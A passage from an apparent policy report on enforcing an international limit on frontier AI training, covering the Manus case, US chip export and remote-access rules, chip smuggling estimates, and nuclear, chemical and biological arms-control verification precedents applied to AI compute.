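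A Security Council resolution on AI modelled on Resolution 1540 would have two weaknesses. Resolution 1540 depends on national governments to carry it out, and its committee can review their reports but cannot penalise them, so many countries' laws still have gaps after two decades. The resolution also defines a non-state actor as someone acting without a state's lawful authority. Under the same definition, a country that rejected the restrictions could exempt a company's project from the ban by authorising it. Agreement between Washington and Beijing would not be enough to pass such a resolution, which would need nine of the Council's fifteen votes and could be vetoed by Russia, Britain or France.

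### Manus

The Chinese-founded start-up Manus sells an AI agent that carries out tasks such as research with little supervision. Xiao Hong founded a company in Beijing in 2022, and its engineers built the first versions of the agent. According to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *When Chinese Tech Leaves China, Beijing Follows*, Manus raised $75 million from the American venture firm Benchmark soon after its launch in March 2025, and the US Treasury began to look into its Chinese links. Manus then moved to Singapore, closed its offices in China and laid off staff there. The foundation calls such moves "Singapore-washing" and thinks they had become practically necessary for Chinese start-ups that wanted American money.

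Geopolitechs' *China’s Quasi-Official Readout on the Manus Case* relays the view of Xu Shan, of the Chinese research institute CAICT, that Manus's core algorithm work and model training were increasingly concentrated in Singapore. In December 2025 Meta bought Manus for a reported $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Meta promised that no Chinese ownership would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China, according to the Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026).

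China's commerce ministry announced an inquiry within days. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reports that officials called Xiao and his chief scientist to Beijing in March and then barred them from leaving the country. On 27 April China's top planning agency prohibited the acquisition in a one-line statement and told the parties to withdraw.

The order gave no reasons, but a Chinese disputes lawyer writing for the legal directory Chambers infers them from its wording. China's law covers investment that foreigners make in the country "directly or indirectly", and the order referred to the Manus "project" instead of shares in a Singapore company. On this reading, the officials treated the research in Beijing, the move and the sale as a single matter, which the early work linked to Chinese territory. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, also expects Chinese regulators to look past where a company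 is registered to where its technology, staff and data came from. Neither writer identifies a clear point at which a company stops being Chinese.

China could enforce the order because the founders were in Beijing and Meta earned revenue from China. Meta's main services are blocked there, but Chinese advertisers buy a lot of its advertising, which the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada considers the likely reason Meta complied without a challenge. A Brussels lawyer told Reuters (Wu, Chen and Baptista) that the move to Singapore would make the order harder to enforce, but that Beijing could go after Meta's assets in China. A buyer with no Chinese revenue, and founders who stayed abroad, might have ignored the order.

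Meta cut Manus off from its internal data systems in early June, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). Earlier shareholders, including Tencent, bought the company back for $2 billion, and it resumed independent operation on 1 September, as the business outlet Caixin reported in *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026). In October it raised more than US$500 million. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), which uses Singapore dollars in its title, adds that Manus has considered a joint venture incorporated in China. A Hong Kong listing could follow, though not before 2027.

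The Manus case is a better precedent for undoing a sale than for stopping dangerous work. The order to undo Meta's purchase came four months after the deal, and Manus needed another four months to become independent again. A frontier training run could be completed in either period. Development in Singapore continued while the founders were unable to leave China. Meta also had access to the technology for months, and BISI's *The Manus Case and Cross-border Tech Control* notes that some observers therefore regard the order as largely symbolic.

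Beijing has since tried to act earlier. Regulations on outward investment, in force since 1 July 2026, require approval for a very broad range of deals involving Chinese-linked technology or personnel. Fines can reach 10% of a deal's value.

### Staff who cannot leave

China now restricts people as well as companies. Rules in force since 15 September 2026 allow it to stop citizens from leaving the country if they violate its technology export rules, according to AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Citizens who break the law abroad can face a travel ban of six months to three years once they return.

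Controls on AI specialists are tighter still. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg reporting, says China has limited foreign travel by leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek since early 2026. Beijing has since begun requiring the spouses and children of some executives to get permission as well.

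Such limits can keep a team together, but also give ambitious people a reason to leave before they become important enough to restrict. Duncan Clark, an adviser quoted in IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*, thinks founders will learn that "if you start in China, you stay in China". Some may therefore decide to start their companies elsewhere.

A democracy would struggle to stop researchers from leaving, because human-rights law protects the right to leave one's country, although it allows exceptions for national security. The United States has instead restricted the work they can do. Since October 2022, its citizens and permanent residents have needed a licence to support advanced chipmaking in China, even if they live there. Under a similar rule for AI, researchers could still move abroad, but they could not safely return if they did the forbidden work there.

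### Has AI regulation driven companies out?

There is good evidence that rules on investment and hardware push AI work abroad. Manus left China largely to keep its access to American capital, and Chinese companies train on chips in Southeast Asia because US export controls keep many of those chips out of China. Zhou says start-ups also go offshore for looser rules on data and technology exports.

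The evidence that safety rules drive AI work abroad is much weaker and consists mostly of threats. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the European Union if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, then withdrew the remark within days. Meta kept some of its 2024 models out of Europe because of regulatory uncertainty, which left Europeans with fewer products but didn't move a laboratory. Opponents of a California safety bill warned in 2024 that developers would leave the state, but the governor vetoed the bill, so the warning was never tested. He signed a milder law the next year, and OpenAI and Anthropic stayed in San Francisco.

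These cases provide little evidence about a hard cap, because none of the rules stopped a leading developer from training its next model. The earlier arithmetic suggests that companies will accept paperwork and tests. They may well respond differently to a ban on their main product, which no country has tried.

### Open weights

A developer can also make a model available abroad without relocating by publishing its weights, because customs officers can't stop the file at a border. A government can act only against the developer, before publication. The Biden administration's January 2025 rule would have required export licences for the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration dropped the rule before companies had to comply.

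If the developer is in a country outside the agreement, the parties lose even that chance. They could order websites to remove the file and punish companies that use it, which would discourage ordinary businesses but do less to stop a small group with its own hardware. A model with a trillion weights, compressed to half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes. It fits on seven H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and the MIRI draft would require monitoring only for clusters of more than sixteen.

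Published model weights also make it cheaper to move work abroad, because a team can modify an existing model instead of training a new one. A team abroad could reach the MIRI draft's limit on such modifications for about $100,000, a tenth of the cost of a training run at the draft's main limit.

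## Controlling supply: from nuclear exports to AI chips

A model file can cross any border, but very few companies can make the chips needed to train a new frontier model. If the governments that host those companies agree on who may buy the chips, they can restrain states that never joined an agreement on AI. Exporting countries have been trying to do this with nuclear technology for fifty years.

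### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

In May 1974 India set off a nuclear explosion with plutonium from a research reactor. Canada had supplied the reactor and the United States had supplied heavy water for it, both on the understanding that India would use them peacefully. India said the explosion was peaceful. It had never signed the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the treaty's ban on acquiring nuclear explosives did not apply to it.

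Seven of the main nuclear exporters, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975 to set their own export rules, and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1978 the group published guidelines with a list of items, such as reactors and enrichment equipment, that members should export only if the buyer accepts international inspections and promises not to make explosives. The group now has 48 members. Each government applies the guidelines, which are not a treaty, through its own export laws, and the group has no penalty for a member that ignores them. It can also make exceptions, as it did for India in 2008.

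The guidelines worked best when a country tried to buy a whole plant. Under American pressure, France dropped plans to sell plutonium-extraction plants to South Korea in 1976 and to Pakistan in 1978. Few companies could build such a plant, and everyone involved knew it could produce plutonium for weapons.

### The Khan network

Parts were much harder to control. In the early 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium in centrifuges. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and the names of Urenco's suppliers. Pakistan then bought components from European companies, often legally, because export control lists then covered complete centrifuges much better than their parts. By the mid-1980s Pakistan could enrich uranium to weapons grade.

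From the late 1980s Khan and his associates sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. A factory in Malaysia, which had weak export controls, made thousands of centrifuge parts for Libya. The company that owned the factory said it had thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. In October 2003 American and British intelligence tracked a ship carrying the parts, and the ship's German operator agreed to divert it to Italy. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, and the president pardoned him the next day.

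Export paperwork had not exposed Khan's network. Some of the sellers were in countries outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group, others didn't ask what the parts were for, and Khan already had the designs. But the controls did slow his customers down. Libya spent years and tens of millions of dollars without ever having a working enrichment plant, partly because it couldn't make what it failed to buy. Pakistan, which had trained engineers, needed about a decade.

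Inspectors found in 1991 that Iraq had bought much of the equipment for a secret nuclear weapons programme from Western companies. In response, the exporters' group added a second control list, covering goods with both nuclear and non-nuclear uses.

### Why a few countries control AI chips

Advanced AI chips are harder to make than centrifuges, and their production is more concentrated. Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which use very short-wavelength light to print the finest features on a chip. Each machine costs well over $100 million. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses them to manufacture nearly all the leading AI chips, including those that Nvidia designs in California. An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Only three companies make this memory in large volumes: SK Hynix and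 Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States.

The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States could therefore cut off most of the world from advanced chips if they acted together, with Japan's help on other chipmaking equipment. The United States can also restrict chips made abroad through its foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, a chip made in Taiwan can need an American export licence because its manufacturer used American tools or software, as every advanced chip factory does.

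The chokepoint is incomplete. ASML also makes an older type of machine that uses deep-ultraviolet light, and it sold many to China. SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, uses them to make AI chips by exposing each layer several times, which is slow and ruins more chips. The Netherlands and Japan have restricted some of this equipment since 2023. Some US senators think they should do more, and one proposal would compel both countries to match American restrictions, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

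Chips are also much harder to track after a sale. Exporters sell a handful of reactors a year, and inspectors can visit each one for decades, while Nvidia sells millions of chips, each small enough for a person to carry. American controls have mostly relied on what buyers declare before the sale. In 2025 the US export control agency had one officer to check on buyers across Southeast Asia and Australia.

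### American controls from 2022 to May 2026

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, began requiring licences to send advanced AI chips, and the equipment to make them, to China. The rule covered chips that combined high processing power with fast links to other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which had slower links but nearly the same processing power. A year later the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap by dropping the test for link speed and requiring a licence for any data-centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of about 2,400, or 15% of an H100's. Designers can nearly always build a product just below a published threshold, much as Pakistan's nuclear suppliers could sell parts that no control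 list named.

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added controls on high-bandwidth memory and more types of chipmaking equipment. The memory controls targeted China's own AI chips, which need this memory as much as Nvidia's do.

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration published the most ambitious rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Under its three tiers, eighteen close allies could have bought chips fairly freely, countries under a US arms embargo could have bought almost none, and most other countries would have had national quotas. Two days before the 15 May compliance deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the announcement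 followed protests from industry and from American partners and allies.

The AI Diffusion Rule has come closest so far to the worldwide supply control that an international limit would need. It failed before it took effect, partly because friendly countries resented a quota that one government had set for them. Quotas under a treaty might meet less resistance, since the countries would have agreed to them in return for something.

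In January 2026 the United States loosened its controls. President Trump had already announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, which has the same processing power as an H100 but more memory, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal for such sales with case-by-case review. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, a chip qualifies if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The TPP limit is just high enough to include AMD's MI325X, at about 20,900, but excludes Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

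The seller must also certify that American customers won't have to wait longer, that an American laboratory has tested the shipment, and that the buyer will screen remote users. The total processing power of a product sent to China may not exceed half the processing power of that product shipped to American customers. If Nvidia had supplied 400,000 H200s in the United States, it could send 200,000 to China, enough for four clusters of 50,000. The government collects its share through a 25% tariff as the chips pass through the United States.

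Under the new policy, a Chinese company could hope for approval to buy H200s for a data centre in Shanghai, but, oddly, officials would still refuse the same chips for its subsidiary in Malaysia by default.

Many exporters were unsure whether the subsidiary needed a licence. The licence requirement for companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate, dated from November 2023. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved it to a different section of the regulations as part of a new worldwide system. When the Trump administration said it wouldn't enforce the new system, companies asked whether the old requirement had gone too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), posted on Sunday 31 May, explains this history and says the requirement had remained in force.

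By then the confusion had lasted about a year. The South China Morning Post's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments*, a Reuters report, quotes a chip industry source's estimate that hundreds of thousands of advanced chips had gone to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries in that time. The estimate comes from one anonymous person and could be well off, but if it is roughly right, an unclear sentence in the regulations let Chinese companies obtain about as much computing power as smuggling did. For example, 300,000 Blackwell B200s, at about 2.3 H100-equivalents each, would match Epoch AI's median estimate of all the computing power smuggled into China through 2025.

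The guidance applied only to future sales. Data centres that already had the chips could keep running and servicing them, according to The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole*.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Even after May, a Chinese company could rent the chips it was not allowed to buy. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this to an official opinion from January 2009, which the bureau reaffirmed in 2014. In that opinion, the bureau held that selling computing over a network is not an export, because nothing leaves the data centre. This reasoning made sense when the worry was someone shipping a machine to a weapons laboratory, but it makes less sense when the dangerous product is a trained model, which a customer can produce without touching the hardware.

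The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It leaves the old opinion partly in place and regulates how data centres use the chips. Anyone who exports advanced chips, or transfers them within a foreign country, now needs a licence if they know a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing to companies from China or another country under a US arms embargo, or from Macau. If a data centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator must get the licence.

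Computing becomes significant above 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. In H100s, that is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758

The threshold of 758 H100s also equals about 330 B200s. The American rule is meant to keep Chinese companies from competing at the frontier. At 50% utilisation, 758 H100s would take about eight and a half years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, so nobody below the threshold can train a frontier model in a useful time. But the same chips would take 31 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty bans training runs. The threshold is also 47 times higher than the 16 H100-equivalents at which monitoring would start under that draft. A treaty meant to stop small runs would need a much lower threshold, which would affect far more customers.

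An operator can't avoid the threshold simply by splitting a cluster between buildings. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", meaning facilities on a network that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The firm expects how capacity is added up to be one of the main subjects of public comment, and it advises operators with several sites to check whether those sites would be counted together.

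The rule identifies customers by where they or their ultimate parent companies have their headquarters. It therefore covers Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore, but it may not cover a company that has really moved there, as Manus did before Meta bought it. Under the rule, data centres checking their customers should look for direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control, but on a plain reading the licence requirement itself depends on headquarters. A company that Beijing treated as Chinese could therefore count as Singaporean under the American rule.

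A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, because the bureau considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable. Companies with American headquarters are exempt, so Microsoft can build data centres in Johor more easily than a Malaysian company can. Exempt companies must file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The bureau also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter licensing.

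Data centres that were already selling significant computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that don't "face future export restrictions", which seems to mean losing access to new chips rather than having to switch off old ones. Morrison Foerster thinks several of the bureau's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals are open to dispute.

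The rule has gaps. It exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that suggests videos or products, although the same chips can train a language model. It also applies only to an export or a transfer abroad, so it seems not to cover chips that stay in the United States. Nanos, Patel and Sherman note in *No Red Flags* (2026) that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. American inspectors could at least inspect those centres.

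The last part of the rule requires manufacturers to presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise. They now have fewer ways to do so when the designer comes from a country subject to licence requirements. TSMC had earlier made more than two million pieces of AI chips, by outside estimates, for a customer that passed them to Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer. TSMC stopped the shipments in late 2024. The rule also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights.

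Companies reacted quickly. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, that operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had paused loans for such projects. A written rule alone can apparently have large effects within three weeks if sellers fear losing access to American technology. It is too early to know whether Chinese customers have lost much computing power.

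### How many chips get through

Chip smuggling goes unreported, so analysts look for signs of it in trade statistics. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, although trade statistics never match exactly and many servers contain no restricted chips.

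Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells data on the chip industry, estimate that Nvidia chips with a combined power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China despite the restrictions. If each H100 draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s, or more if many of the chips are newer and more efficient. This estimate is higher than Epoch AI's median of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 but within Epoch AI's range, and it probably includes chips that arrived in 2026.

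Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan records to China, largely because China counts goods by where they were made and Taiwan by where it sends them. Even a server that passes legally through a third country adds to the gap. The prices are more convincing. Servers that reached China through Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far more than ordinary servers.

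Renting chips abroad may matter as much as smuggling them. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of South China Morning Post reporting, puts China's remote access to foreign computing at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That forecast came out three weeks before the remote-access rule and now looks too high. Grunewald's *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute.

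### Prosecutions

The United States and Singapore have brought criminal cases. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers worth about $390 million that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a case against a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, and a Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty. According to The Next Web, American prosecutors also allege that a Thai company helped route Nvidia chips to Alibaba. Although these sums are large for criminal cases, they are small compared with the billions missing from the trade statistics.

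The biggest investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese customers. It bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers, according to Grunewald. Renting them out was not clearly illegal at the time, but American officials suspect that some of the chips reached China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive.

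Enforcement can be slow. The Commerce Department says it began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and made on-site checks with the Singapore police soon afterwards. The Justice Department then took over, and the criminal investigation was still open in November 2026. A company with that many chips could have completed several large training runs in that time.

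Politics may have contributed to the delay. The Treasury secretary complained publicly that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed. ABC News reports that Trump suggested the commerce secretary might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the press release for the November rule, says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, which is unusual for a rule that the bureau has to enforce. The government also uses chip sales as leverage in talks with Beijing, so its incentive to enforce the rules changes with the talks. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has had a similar problem. Washington was slow to act on what it knew about Pakistan's bomb programme in the 1980s because it needed Pakistan's help against Soviet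 forces in Afghanistan.

### Checking where chips are

Regulators would depend less on customs declarations and informants if they could check a chip's location remotely. A chip can answer a signed message from a server at a known location, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light. A reply within a thousandth of a second means the chip is within 150 kilometres of the server. That is precise enough to show whether a chip is in Singapore or Shanghai, but not which building it is in.

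Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional software for customers who want to check the location of their chips. One Senate bill that ABC News described in November 2026 would have the Commerce Department track AI chips to keep them out of unauthorised places, but Congress had not passed it. The January conditions for H200 sales include laboratory tests and a description of physical security at the buyer's site, but Baker McKenzie's list of them has no electronic location check.

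Chinese officials distrust chips that report their location. In July 2025 they summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and remote shutdown functions in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied having built such functions. The officials' worry is reasonable, since a chip that reports its location to a foreign company could have other hidden functions. A treaty could partly address this by letting both countries examine the chip's design and receive the same data. It couldn't do much about chips already in use, some of which may never connect to an outside network.

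### Do the controls slow China down or make it self-sufficient?

One piece of evidence that the controls work is how little compute Huawei produces. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate for Epoch AI that Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less total compute than Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and each is less powerful. Huawei has ambitious plans to improve its chips and connect more of them into single systems, and it recently brought some of those plans forward. Somala and Bye expect big gains by 2030 but think Huawei is unlikely to catch up, because export controls limit the things it most needs to grow. China also has other chip designers, so its total output is higher than Huawei's alone.

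Chinese developers also act as if they are short of chips. They pay smugglers' prices and rent hardware thousands of kilometres away. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. If Grunewald is right that almost half of China's AI compute is smuggled or rented, the controls have leaked badly, and China would lose that compute if the leaks stopped.

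Critics reply that the controls have pushed Chinese AI companies to buy from Huawei. Before 2022, these companies had little reason to choose a slower domestic chip with worse software. Now they can't count on Nvidia, and the government encourages them to buy Chinese. Their orders help pay for Huawei's next designs and give engineers a reason to fix the software. Nvidia, which lost most of its Chinese market, argues that American companies should compete there instead of leaving it to Huawei.

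India's reactors offer a rough comparison. After India's 1974 nuclear test, Canada stopped its nuclear cooperation, and India finished the reactors that Canadian engineers had helped to start. It then built more reactors to similar designs, along with its own heavy-water plants. For decades most of its reactors were small and often short of fuel. Cutting India off therefore led it to develop an independent industry, but slowly and at great expense.

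China was trying to become self-sufficient in chips long before the US export controls of October 2022. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and published targets the next year. The controls probably made the effort more urgent, but it is hard to say by how much, because nobody can observe what China would have done if it could still buy Nvidia chips freely.

Separating chips from the machines that make them resolves part of the disagreement. Refusing to sell chips raises demand for Huawei's products, while refusing to sell memory and lithography machines limits how many Huawei can supply. A government that wanted to keep China dependent would sell the chips and withhold the machines. Selling H200s while restricting equipment is close to that policy, although the 25% payment suggests revenue mattered too. The drawback is that China gets more compute immediately.

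The case for the controls also depends on which years matter most. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, puts recursive self-improvement at the centre of the debate over American technology controls. To someone who expects AI to take over most AI research within three or four years, China's compute in 2028 matters far more than a strong Huawei in 2038. To someone who expects slower change, the controls could trade a lasting advantage for a temporary one. Rhodium Group considers a deal-making approach and strict enforcement but thinks a middle path is more likely. Judging by the output figures, the controls have clearly slowed China so far, but their ability to do so for decades is unproven.

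### Supply control under a shared limit

All these rules are designed to keep one country behind another. Under an agreement between the United States and China, the two countries would instead need to decide together who else could buy chips. The Nuclear Suppliers Group is an encouraging precedent, since American and Soviet officials both took part in it throughout the later Cold War. But both superpowers already had all the nuclear weapons they wanted and lost nothing by denying them to others, whereas under a limit on AI, China and the United States would also have to restrict themselves.

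China would also have to open its own factories to inspection, because even strict supply controls on Nvidia and TSMC would not affect Huawei's chips. Huawei may make too few chips to win a race, but it makes easily enough to break a strict limit. If Nvidia produced ten million H100-equivalents in a year (a round number for illustration) and Huawei produced one twenty-fifth as many, Huawei would make 400,000, enough for eight clusters of 50,000. If 1% of them went missing, someone would have 4,000, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about six days.

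How much the loss of American leverage matters depends on whether China joins the agreement. If China can make its own chips and stays outside, it can also supply other countries that stay outside. If it joins, a second chip industry is mainly a second set of factories to monitor. Having its own industry may also give Beijing a reason to join, since it would no longer be accepting a limit that was possible only because China depended on foreign companies' products.

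Supply control also does little about chips that customers already have. While countries are racing to develop AI, those chips matter less each year because new ones are much faster. But if an agreement sets a fixed limit on AI development, an overlooked warehouse of H100s becomes a larger threat the longer it runs, because algorithms keep improving.

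## Detecting violations: inspections and hidden data centres

Sales records can show who bought a shipment of AI chips, but not what the buyer trained or whether some of the chips later disappeared. Finding that out requires verification, the methods parties use to check that others are keeping the rules. Verification has a mixed record in arms control. Iraq and the Soviet Union both ran large secret weapons programmes for years while they belonged to the treaties that banned them.

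### Iraq's undeclared uranium

Iraq joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its nuclear material. Inspectors came to the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad about twice a year, counted the reactor fuel and found that it matched Iraq's declaration. But during the 1980s thousands of Iraqis worked secretly on enriching uranium, some of them at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors never entered. The inspectors could in principle ask to see other places, but in practice they checked what a country had declared.

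Iraq's uranium enrichment programme came to light only because Iraq lost the Gulf War. In April 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to open any site the inspectors chose. A defector described the enrichment work, and in June an inspection team photographed trucks leaving a base near Fallujah with parts of calutrons, machines that separate uranium isotopes with giant magnets. Iraqi soldiers fired over the team's heads. Western intelligence agencies had largely missed the calutrons, partly because the United States had abandoned the method after the Second World War and few analysts expected anyone to revive it.

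In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that widens what a state must declare and where inspectors may go. A state that accepts it has to report uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, and nuclear research, even if it uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit on 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice for another building on a site they are already inspecting. They can also wipe surfaces to check for particles of enriched uranium. The protocol is optional. Around 140 countries have accepted it, but Brazil and Egypt, among others, have not.

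An AI treaty would need to give inspectors the same right that nuclear inspectors have to check neighbouring buildings, since a country could open one data hall to them and use another for forbidden training. Inspectors couldn't rely on wipe samples, which can reveal traces of uranium years later, because a finished training run leaves no such residue.

Iraq also shows how hard it is to prove that nothing is hidden. Inspectors returned in November 2002 and by the following March had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and Britain invaded anyway, and their own search later confirmed that the inspectors were right.

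### Inspecting the chemical industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 parties and a permanent inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). States declare their weapons and the commercial plants that handle chemicals of concern. Inspectors watched the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared agent, which ended in July 2023 when the United States destroyed the last of its stocks. They also visit about 240 commercial plants in a typical year and compare the equipment and records with the declaration. Under a practice known as managed access, a company can shield unrelated trade secrets from inspectors. AI companies would want similar protection for their model weights.

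Any party to the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site anywhere on another party's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. (Under the MIRI draft, by contrast, a challenge inspection would need the approval of a council on which the accused state may sit.) The state can then bargain over what the team may see, but it must let the team inside the perimeter within 108 hours of its arrival. That is too little time to dismantle a chemical plant without leaving traces but plenty to delete files, so inspectors in an AI case would have to rely on the chips themselves and on records they had collected earlier.

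No state has requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Governments have been reluctant to reveal their intelligence, invite a retaliatory demand or risk finding nothing. Even Syria never faced one. It joined the convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but inspectors kept finding gaps in its declaration, and OPCW investigators later concluded that its forces had continued to use sarin and chlorine. After the government fell in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that more than a hundred suspect sites might remain. Routine inspections have worked much better than the challenge procedure because they don't require one state to accuse another.

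### The Soviet biological programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government helped launch the convention and expanded its own weapons programme at about the same time. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that also made vaccines and drugs. At its height, the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

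In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. The US government suspected a weapons accident, but some American scientists found the official story plausible, and the dispute lasted more than a decade. Satellites could photograph the buildings, but a factory that grows bacteria for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for weapons.

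Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, finally settled most of the questions about the Soviet biological weapons programme when he defected to Britain in October 1989 and described it from the inside. British and American officials then pressed Moscow until it let them visit several Biopreparat sites in 1991. President Yeltsin admitted the military origin of the Sverdlovsk outbreak in 1992, but Russia has never opened its military biological laboratories.

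Data centres resemble vaccine factories in this respect, so the Soviet case is a strong argument for protecting informants. But it also shows the risk of relying on them, because a programme with tens of thousands of staff ran for about fifteen years before a senior insider exposed it. A secret AI project might need only a few hundred people.

### Checking what declared chips are doing

A rack of AI chips looks the same whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Baker and colleagues therefore propose six largely independent ways of checking, which they call layers. Three use hardware: security features inside the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer, if fully developed, should be able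 to expose a violation on its own.

Inspectors first have to know where the chips are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a plan in which governments register every AI chip's owner and location, inspectors check a random sample in person, and cameras watch for chips leaving. Suppose a data centre declares 10,000 chips but has moved 500 of them elsewhere. An inspector who looks for 100 serial numbers picked at random has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one missing. If only 50 chips have gone, the same check misses them about 60% of the time, and detection then depends on the cameras.

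To check how the operator uses the chips, inspectors can rerun parts of its declared work. Developers save copies of a model at intervals while it trains. The inspectors take one saved copy, run the declared code on the declared data and check whether the result matches the next copy. If it does for several randomly chosen intervals, the developer's account is probably true. The inspectors need a computer cluster that both governments trust not to leak the model, which Scher and Thiergart admit is a lot to ask.

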